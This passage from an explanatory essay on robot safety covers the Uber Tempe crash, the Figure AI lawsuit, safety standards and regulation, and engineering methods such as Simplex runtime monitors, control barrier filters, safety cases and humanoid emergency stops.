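4. With 1.2 seconds left, she was fully in the car's path and it could no longer steer round her. Avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. For such emergencies, Uber had programmed the software to hold back the brakes for one second.
5. With 0.2 seconds left, the software still could not avoid her within its braking limit. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften a collision, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually.
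6. The operator, who had been looking down until about a second before the impact, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The sensors had detected her when she was about 105 metres away, and a car braking fully from 44 miles per hour on that road needs about 21 metres to stop.

### What Uber could have foreseen

The software did not allow for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people doing so. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorized dummies, partly to prepare them for jaywalkers. If it had also tested the software there with a dummy pushing a bicycle, it might well have discovered the problem. The exact sequence of classifications was probably unforeseeable, because it depended on how the sensors registered one woman and her bicycle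 at night. But the programmers could have seen from the design that each new classification erased the record of an object's movement, so the failure to predict her path was foreseeable, even though it was not foreseen.

Uber's designers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and they expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. They seem not to have considered that the software might recognize a hazard so late that one second was most of the time remaining, though that was foreseeable too. The delay probably mattered less than the lost tracking history, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car that began to brake 1.2 seconds before impact within Uber's limits would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 miles per hour. When Uber simulated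 the crash with improved software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. Its engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so this was an easier test than the original software had faced.

The Volvo's own automatic braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have confused each other, and the car's brake unit had no rule for choosing between their commands. Engineers had foreseen these conflicts and avoided them by giving up Volvo's system as a safeguard. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in a good result, but Thatcham Research,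 a British test organization, reached a similar conclusion with a real car and a dummy. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system should control the brakes. Both systems were running when Uber resumed road tests nine months later, so the conflicts could have been resolved earlier with more work.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), Cruise used two people per car. The operator in the Tempe crash had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. On her last trip, she spent about a third of the time looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent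 the crash.

Her inattention was foreseeable, and Uber had already seen it in other operators. Decades of research had shown that people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. In the 11 months up to February 2018, Uber's managers had identified 18 operators who broke the rule against phones. They retrained nine and dismissed nine, but they seldom watched the videos from the cameras inside the cars unless somebody had reported a problem.

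Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. This helps to explain how Uber made decisions that each had a reason but were dangerous in combination. Holding back the brakes made sense only if the operator was alert, yet Uber had removed the second operator and switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Even without predicting the woman's arrival, someone could have noticed that a distracted operator would leave the car with no effective emergency braking.

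The crash happened during a test, on a route Uber's cars had already driven about 50,000 times, so a lack of testing does not fully explain it. By removing the second operator, Uber reduced the labour needed for each car and moved some of the risk onto people outside it. A firm that can cut costs this way may test a lot and still put too little effort into making the tests safe.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016) argues that people may blame the nearest human for an automated system's failure even though that person had little control over it. The idea fits this case only partly, because the operator could have braked at any time. But prosecutors charged her and not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. If an employee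 takes much of the blame, the firm may bear less of the cost of an accident and so have less reason to prevent the next one.

### Liability and reputation

Accidents can nevertheless cost a company far more than the harm they do. After the Tempe crash, Uber stopped all its road tests and closed its Tempe operation. It later resumed testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 miles per hour, and sold its self-driving division in 2020. Cruise went out of business after its crash. If an accident that causes $5 million of harm can destroy a $500 million business, the owner has a strong reason to test, perhaps more than is worthwhile for society.

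Liability and reputation give firms an uneven incentive to test. If a start-up with $10 million causes $100 million of harm, it can lose at most a tenth of that amount. A maker pays nothing for harm that nobody traces back to its robot. And a firm gains reputation from testing before an accident only if customers and investors can tell a well-tested robot from a badly tested one.

### Humanoid robots

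In late 2025, Robert Gruendel sued Figure AI, an American start-up that makes humanoid robots, in a federal court in California. He had been the company's head of product safety. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel says that Figure dismissed him after he warned its chief executive and chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door. He says the company asked him for a safety plan to present to two prospective investors, then "gutted" the plan in the month that it closed a funding round. Figure says that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

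A complaint gives only one side's account, so it cannot establish that Figure tested its robots badly. If Gruendel's claim about the plan is true, the argument from reputation is weaker, because investors who read a safety plan may not know whether the company will follow it. The robots' strength should not have surprised anyone. Engineers can use an arm's motors and gears to calculate how hard it can push, which is much easier than predicting when it will move wrongly.

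Figure forecasts that more than 200,000 of its robots will be in factories and homes by 2029. If each worked ten hours a day, a failure that happens once every 100,000 hours would occur about 20 times a day across the fleet. The 30,000-hour test described earlier would probably miss it.

Kolhar, a test engineer at Figure who writes in a personal capacity, says anyone can now buy a humanoid robot for $14,000 with no reviewed safety certification or standard test. He thinks testing methods have not kept up with the robots' abilities. As a tester, he may be inclined to favour more testing, but he also knows the industry's practices first-hand.

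### Standards and the law

Buyers could learn more from a safety standard than from a company's own assurances, if an independent body checked that the robot met it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has standards for industrial robots and for robots that provide personal care. It has also been working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively. These robots need their own rules, partly because cutting the power makes them fall. Kolhar writes that ISO published the standard in May 2025, but this is doubtful, since it still seemed to be in draft later that year. He adds that it covers only industrial workplaces, so it would not help someone choosing a humanoid to serve diners.

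Companies can usually ignore a standard unless a law or a customer requires it. One engineer told Afzal and colleagues that a government project had prescribed the tests and that several of the company's projects had gone through certification. Another engineer had never tested for certification because nobody required it. These accounts are slight evidence that requirements lead firms to run tests they would otherwise skip.

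In 2018, companies could test self-driving cars on Arizona's roads without applying for permission. The federal government invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, but these were voluntary and did not need approval. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that regulators make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them. It also recommended that Arizona require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before allowing any tests. Such a plan would have cost Uber far less than 50,000 drives.

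The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. Before selling a machine, manufacturers must assess its risks and document how they have reduced them. They can do this themselves for most machines, but an outside body must examine certain safety functions that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. It is less clear how far this requirement covers a control policy that has stopped learning by the time of sale.

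The regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards that could arise as such a machine's behaviour evolves in the way they intended, if those hazards are foreseeable when they put it on the market. They must therefore look for foreseeable failures that they might otherwise miss, like most of those in Tempe, but they cannot be required to list unforeseeable ones. The regulation does not set a single number of test hours for all machines, so firms and assessors still have to decide how much testing is enough.

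### The cost of waiting

More testing can also lead to more deaths if it delays a machine that is safer than people. The NTSB testified to the US Senate that 36,560 people had died on American roads in 2018, mostly in crashes linked to human error, and that automation could reduce the number significantly. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared two policies for driverless cars. One allowed their sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across many assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve, the earlier start nearly always saved more lives in the short term and always did in the long term. In some cases it saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

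A tenth of American driving accounts for about 3,656 deaths a year at the 2018 rate. If driverless cars that are 10% safer than human drivers took over that share, they would save about 366 lives a year. Introducing them five years before cars that are 75% safer would save about 1,830 lives over those five years.

The result depends on the better cars arriving at the same time under either policy. Cars that are 75% safer would save about 2,740 people a year, roughly 2,375 more than the early ones. If public reaction to an early accident delayed the better cars by a year, the delay would more than cancel the benefit of the head start. One death in Tempe stopped Uber's road tests for nine months. But cars may improve faster once they are in use, which would strengthen the case for an early start.

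The argument also depends on knowing that the cars are safer, and demonstrating a 10% reduction in deaths would take billions of miles of driving. It does not support what Uber did in 2018, because the NTSB found that Uber's software was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it replaced. The argument is also weak for the restaurant robot. Human waiters rarely cause deaths, so another year of testing would cost the restaurants some wages but probably wouldn't lead to any deaths.

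## Predicting limits instead of details

Many safety engineers would agree that nobody can predict exactly how a complex robot will behave, but argue that safety doesn't require such predictions. Diners in a restaurant with a robot, for example, need a guarantee that it will never do certain things, such as drive into them. The robot's designers may be able to guarantee this without knowing which route it will take.

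### How far the robot travels before it stops

Suppose the restaurant robot moves at speed v, needs t seconds to begin reacting and then brakes at a constant rate a. It covers vt before it brakes and v²/(2a) while braking, so its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

In the earlier example, the robot's four programs had a total delay of t = 0.45 s. With v = 0.8 m/s and a = 1 m/s², its stopping distance is 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68 m. The robot will therefore stop before reaching anyone who is standing still and more than 0.68 m ahead when they come into view. The calculation doesn't use the robot's plans, so it would still apply if a learned policy replaced the planner.

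It assumes that the sensors detect the person and that the floor is not slippery. If grease halves the braking rate, the stopping distance grows to 1 m. It also assumes that the person stands still. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.6 m/s as the standard walking speed that engineers use when placing safety sensors around machines. The robot needs 0.45 + 0.8 = 1.25 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it covers 2 m in that time. The robot must therefore start reacting when they are 2.68 m apart to stop before they meet, which is about four times the original distance.

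### Limits on speed, force and place

The speed limiter described earlier keeps v in this formula below a set maximum, provided that the motors respond correctly. Designers can also limit force so that the robot can touch people without injuring them. If a motor can turn an arm joint with at most 20 newton-metres, the arm can press with at most 40 newtons at a point half a metre from the joint, or 80 newtons at a quarter of a metre. This limit covers steady pressure but not impact, which depends on mass and speed. A 70 kg robot moving at 0.8 m/s carries about 22 joules of energy, and halving its speed cuts this to under 6. Neither limit prevents injuries from a knife or hot soup that the robot is holding.

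Engineers can also restrict the robot's operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which they have designed and approved it. If the domain includes only flat, dry floors, the assumption about braking is much easier to defend. But somebody has to keep the robot inside its domain, and a map that keeps it out of the cellar won't show where a guest has just spilled a drink. Le Goues and colleagues write that anticipating which features a robot's surroundings will have, and how often, is "plagued with uncertainty".

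### A simple controller behind a complex one

A fixed limit has to be strict enough for the worst case, so it restricts the robot more than necessary the rest of the time. A runtime monitor is a simple, separately checked component that tracks the robot in operation and overrides it only when a limit is near. The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. It has a complex controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a switch between them.

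The computer scientist Lui Sha explains the idea with a sorting problem in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list without changing its items, and then check whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, they use the slow program, so the final list is always correct, whatever errors the fast program makes.

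A robot's commands are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a command is the right one. The Simplex switch therefore tests whether the simple controller could still recover after the command, which is easier to check. In the restaurant robot, the simple controller might brake in a straight line. The switch would accept a command from the policy only if the robot would still have room to stop before reaching the nearest obstacle one cycle later. In Sha's real example, the Boeing 777, the advanced flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older 747's, can handle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, whose backup is a fixed manoeuvre of rolling and pulling up.

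The design guarantees that the robot stays in states from which the simple controller can recover it. Sha's conditions for this guarantee are that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the switch or the simple controller, that both always run on time, and that the simple controller works despite every fault the engineers have allowed for. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace verifying the backup controller in advance. In one case study, neural networks steer groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

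The switch also needs an accurate model of how the robot moves. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tried Simplex on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They calculated in advance from which positions and headings two simple controllers could recover, and then sabotaged the main controller by reversing its turns. In 4,000 simulated runs based on the same equations, the switch looked only 0.05 seconds ahead and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. These are the combined results from the real robot on circular paths:

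| Switch looks ahead | Takeovers by a simple controller | Breaches of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out wheel slip and other effects, so the guarantee based on them did not hold for the real robot. The robot kept within the limit again when the switch looked further ahead, but the switch then also took over sooner, when the main controller might still have coped. The evidence for the limit is now mainly experimental. By the 3/n formula, 70 takeovers without a breach are compatible with a breach rate as high as about one takeover in 23. In a further test, the switch looked 0.6 seconds ahead and guarded a controller that had learned by imitation. Jäger and colleagues list deviations of about 0.4 m for this setup.

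### Correcting each command

A Simplex switch replaces the complex controller for a while. A filter based on a control barrier function instead changes each command as little as it can. The barrier function h(x) is a safety margin that depends on the robot's state x. It is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows a command u only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant. In words, the margin may shrink, but no faster than in proportion to what remains of it. A margin that starts at h₀ is therefore still at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, and it never runs out.

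For example, let h be the robot's distance from a chair minus 0.3 m, and let α be 1 per second. When h is 0.8 m, the robot may approach the chair at up to 0.8 m/s, but when h is 0.2 m, it must slow to 0.2 m/s or less. If a diner then pushes the chair towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the robot must retreat at 0.3 m/s or more to satisfy the inequality. If a wall blocks its retreat, no command can satisfy the inequality.

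The guarantee holds only if the robot starts in a safe state, has accurate positions for itself and the obstacles, carries out commands as the model predicts, and always has a permitted command available. Jäger and colleagues add that such a filter may switch its corrections on and off rapidly near the limit, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors.

Two teams have recently put such filters around π0.5, one of the vision-language-action models discussed earlier. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) enclosed the gripper, wrist and forearm in five imaginary ellipsoids and kept these away from a sixth around an object that the robot should not touch. In simulation, the share of runs that disturbed the object by more than a millimetre fell from 65.6% to 27.3%. Task completion hardly changed, from 62.9% to 61.4%. A small real arm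 touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

The guarantee should bring collisions to zero, but Agarwal explains why it does not apply to the real system. Cameras only estimate the object's shape, the filter updates the object's position only every fifth step, and the arm does not move exactly as the filter assumes. If no permitted command exists, the filter lets the policy's original command through. In one set of simulations, giving the filter the object's exact shape and motion reduced collisions only from 22.4% to 18.4%, so poor perception seems to explain a fairly small part of the remaining collisions.

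In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) protected the whole arm and any object it was holding. The share of simulated runs without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%. They also had a real arm put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball kept getting in its way, and the calculated margin stayed positive throughout. This shows the filter can run fast enough on a real robot, but one trial gives little evidence of how often it would fail. Wilkinson and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the sensors never making an obstacle seem smaller than it is.

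### Proving that a limit holds

Engineers can sometimes prove that a component stays within its limit, as with the speed limiter. A similar proof works for the restaurant robot's Simplex switch. The robot starts at rest, with enough room to stop. In each later cycle, the switch accepts a command only if it leaves enough room to stop. Otherwise the switch brakes, and the previous cycle has left enough room to do so. The robot therefore never reaches a stationary obstacle, however long it runs and whatever commands the policy sends. Undecidability does not rule out this proof, because the proof concerns one simple switch rather than all possible programs.

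No proof can guarantee that a running child will not collide with a robot. In 2013 Stefan Mitsch, Khalil Ghorbal and André Platzer used a computer-assisted prover to establish a weaker limit for a model of a ground robot among moving obstacles: the robot will be standing still if a collision occurs. Their proof, like the one above, is about a model, so someone still has to measure whether a particular floor lets the robot brake at 1 m/s².

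### Looking for unsafe commands

Before engineers can prove that a robot stays within a limit, somebody has to choose the limit. Failure mode and effects analysis looks for parts that might break. Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, looks for commands that would be unsafe even if every part worked. The analysts list the harms they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For the restaurant robot's command to brake, they might write:

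- Missing: the robot does not brake when a child is in its path.
- Given when it should not be: the robot brakes hard while carrying soup, with nothing in its way.
- Badly timed: the robot brakes after the child is already too close.
- Wrong duration: the robot stops braking while the child is still in front of it.

Engineers turn each answer into a constraint and then look for ways the controller might violate it, for example because its position estimate is wrong. A robot with ten commands requires only 40 such questions, whereas one with 20 components has over a million possible groups of components. But each question is open-ended, so Cruise's designers could have asked when pulling over would be unsafe and still not thought of a pedestrian under the car.

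### Writing down the assumptions

A safety case is an argued and evidenced claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It breaks the claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A safety case for the restaurant robot's stopping distance might include these entries:

| Assumption | Evidence before release | Sign in service that it is false |
|---|---|---|
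| Speed never exceeds 0.8 m/s | Proof of the limiter and tests of the wheels | A higher measured speed |
| Braking starts within 0.45 s | Timing analysis and message logs | A late command |
| Braking reaches 1 m/s² | Tests on dry and wet tiles | A slower stop |
| The sensors detect every person in the robot's path | Trials with people of all sizes | A collision or a near miss |

Two standards deal with hazards missing from such a list. ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as glare that hides a pedestrian from a camera. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the known hazards by redesigning or restricting the vehicle. They also run varied tests to find unknown ones, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

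Developers can estimate how much they have missed from how often new situations still turn up. Under a rule that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Turing, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. In the earlier example with 1,000 kinds of odd situation, 30,000 test hours would produce about 300 encounters, and about 222 kinds would turn up exactly once. The next encounter would therefore have a 222/300, or 74%, chance of being of a new kind. The rule does not predict whether the new kind will be dangerous, and it works only if conditions in service resemble those in the tests.

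UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for autonomous products, mainly vehicles. It requires developers to write a safety case and lists many topics the case must address, but it does not prescribe particular tests or a maximum accident rate. It also requires them to monitor the product in service for signs that a claim in the case is false, even if nobody has been hurt. A robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus would be such a sign. Under UL 4600, developers must therefore expect to discover some hazards only after the product is in service. The standard's weakness is that developers write their own safety cases and want a favourable conclusion, although it requires an independent assessment.

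### When the sensors miss a person

Speed limits and simple switches offer little protection if the robot does not detect the person in front of it. Wagner, in *Implications of robot motion planning on testing and validation*, points out that nobody can fully define what makes part of an image a person, so engineers cannot verify the software against a written definition. Instead, they have to show statistically that the software misses people no more often than the safety argument assumes.

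Suppose the safety case assumes one miss in 100,000 encounters. By the 3/n formula, the developers need 300,000 encounters without a miss. If people get in each robot's way 200 times a day, 20 robots will reach that number in 75 days. That is feasible, but the result applies only to similar restaurants and guests. The developers also need another way to find out when the robot has missed somebody.

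Designers can make the problem easier by having the robot stop for anything solid that its laser detects, so that it doesn't have to recognize people. But a laser 10 cm above the floor can detect a diner's ankles and miss an outstretched arm. The designers would then guarantee something easier to achieve but further from what the diners need. A filter that has to identify objects can protect the wrong one. In 6 of 624 simulated runs by Agarwal, a language model misnamed the hazard and the filter guarded a different object.

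### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these methods rely on the robot having a safe action to fall back on, usually stopping. The Cruise crash and the San Francisco power cut showed that pulling over or waiting can also do harm. A humanoid robot has a more basic problem, because it falls over if its power is cut.

An emergency stop on an ordinary machine can simply disconnect the motors. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens design with two monitored switches, in which the part that cuts the power has a calculated rate of 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. Engineers calculate such a figure from data on how quickly the switches wear out and an allowance for both failing together, but nobody could confirm it by testing the whole machine. No comparable figure exists for a humanoid, which must keep its balance to stay safe, so it depends on its computer, sensors and control policy all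 continuing to work.

Ding and colleagues interrupted the radio link to a Unitree G1 humanoid 12 times, and each time the robot came to a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. If the command to stop arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first. Ding and colleagues put the total response time at about 1.1 seconds. A person covers 1.76 m in that time, so the sensor that detects people entering must be at least that far from the hazard, although the robot's whole workspace measured only 3 m by 1.5 m.

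In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to stop the same kind of robot and a monitor to predict whether a stop will succeed. If the monitor predicts failure, the robot goes down with its joints damped instead. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 stops that started from poses in recordings of human movement. In a separate test, the monitor wrongly approved 31 of 797 stops that ended in failure, and wrongly rejected about 10% of the stops that would have succeeded. On a real robot, 28 of 30 attempts to stop during the hardest of five motions appear to have failed. Stops during that motion had also failed every time in simulation, so engineers could predict that the robot would not be able to stop.

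This suggests keeping the robot in states from which it can stop safely, which *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls the "safe-stoppable envelope". In simulations by Long and colleagues, over 94% of stops succeeded at speeds below 2 m/s, so a speed limit would help a lot. But a robot that falls in 1 of 20 emergency stops would still be too unreliable to work as a waiter.

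### When the limits are too strict

A robot can satisfy every limit on collisions by never leaving the kitchen. Suppose the restaurant robot must always be able to stop before it meets a person who walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. With someone 1 m away, its top speed would be 0.13 m/s, and a 10 m delivery at that speed would take 76 seconds instead of 12.5. With someone closer than 0.72 m, it could not move at all, because the person could reach it before it began to react, so it would hardly ever deliver anything in a full dining room.

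The designers could relax the limit and promise only that the robot will not hit anyone who is standing still. This reduces the distance it needs at full speed to 0.68 m, but someone walking towards the robot could meet it while it is still moving, so guests would have to keep out of its way. It may be reasonable to expect this of adults, but less so of toddlers.

The experiments suggest that caution interferes with tasks to varying degrees. When the obstacle stood still, Agarwal's filter increased the share of runs that were safe but unsuccessful from 1.5% to 21.9%. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter raised the overall success rate from 49.1% to 55.5%, probably because collisions had been spoiling many tasks. But in tasks that varied the object to be picked up, the success rate fell from 49.5% to 39%. Some attempts failed because the policy tried to pick up an object that the filter prevented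 it from touching.

### Do the three reasons return?

All three reasons for unpredictability also affect the assumptions behind these limits. Jäger and colleagues showed how controllers can interact. When the switch looked half a second ahead, each simple controller alone kept the robot within 1 m of its path, and all three breaches occurred when the robot could switch between them. Filters and policies interact too, since a policy such as π0.5 may plan several movements ahead without accounting for the filter's corrections. Incomplete understanding is a problem when engineers leave wheel slip out of a model or cannot define a person, and insufficient testing is a problem when they have to measure a very small rate of missed detections.

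This is still a smaller problem than forecasting the robot's exact behaviour, which would depend on every component and every guest. The stopping-distance bound depends on only a few assumptions, which fit in a table. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using test results to set the thresholds of runtime monitors, because neither testing nor proof alone can ensure that a robot with learned parts will meet only situations its makers anticipated.

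A robot can also check some of the assumptions while it works. It can measure how quickly it slows each time it brakes, and reduce its top speed if the floor seems slippery. It can log every late message. But it cannot count the people it has failed to detect, because they do not appear in its records. The designers will learn about them only from another sensor, a witness or an injury.
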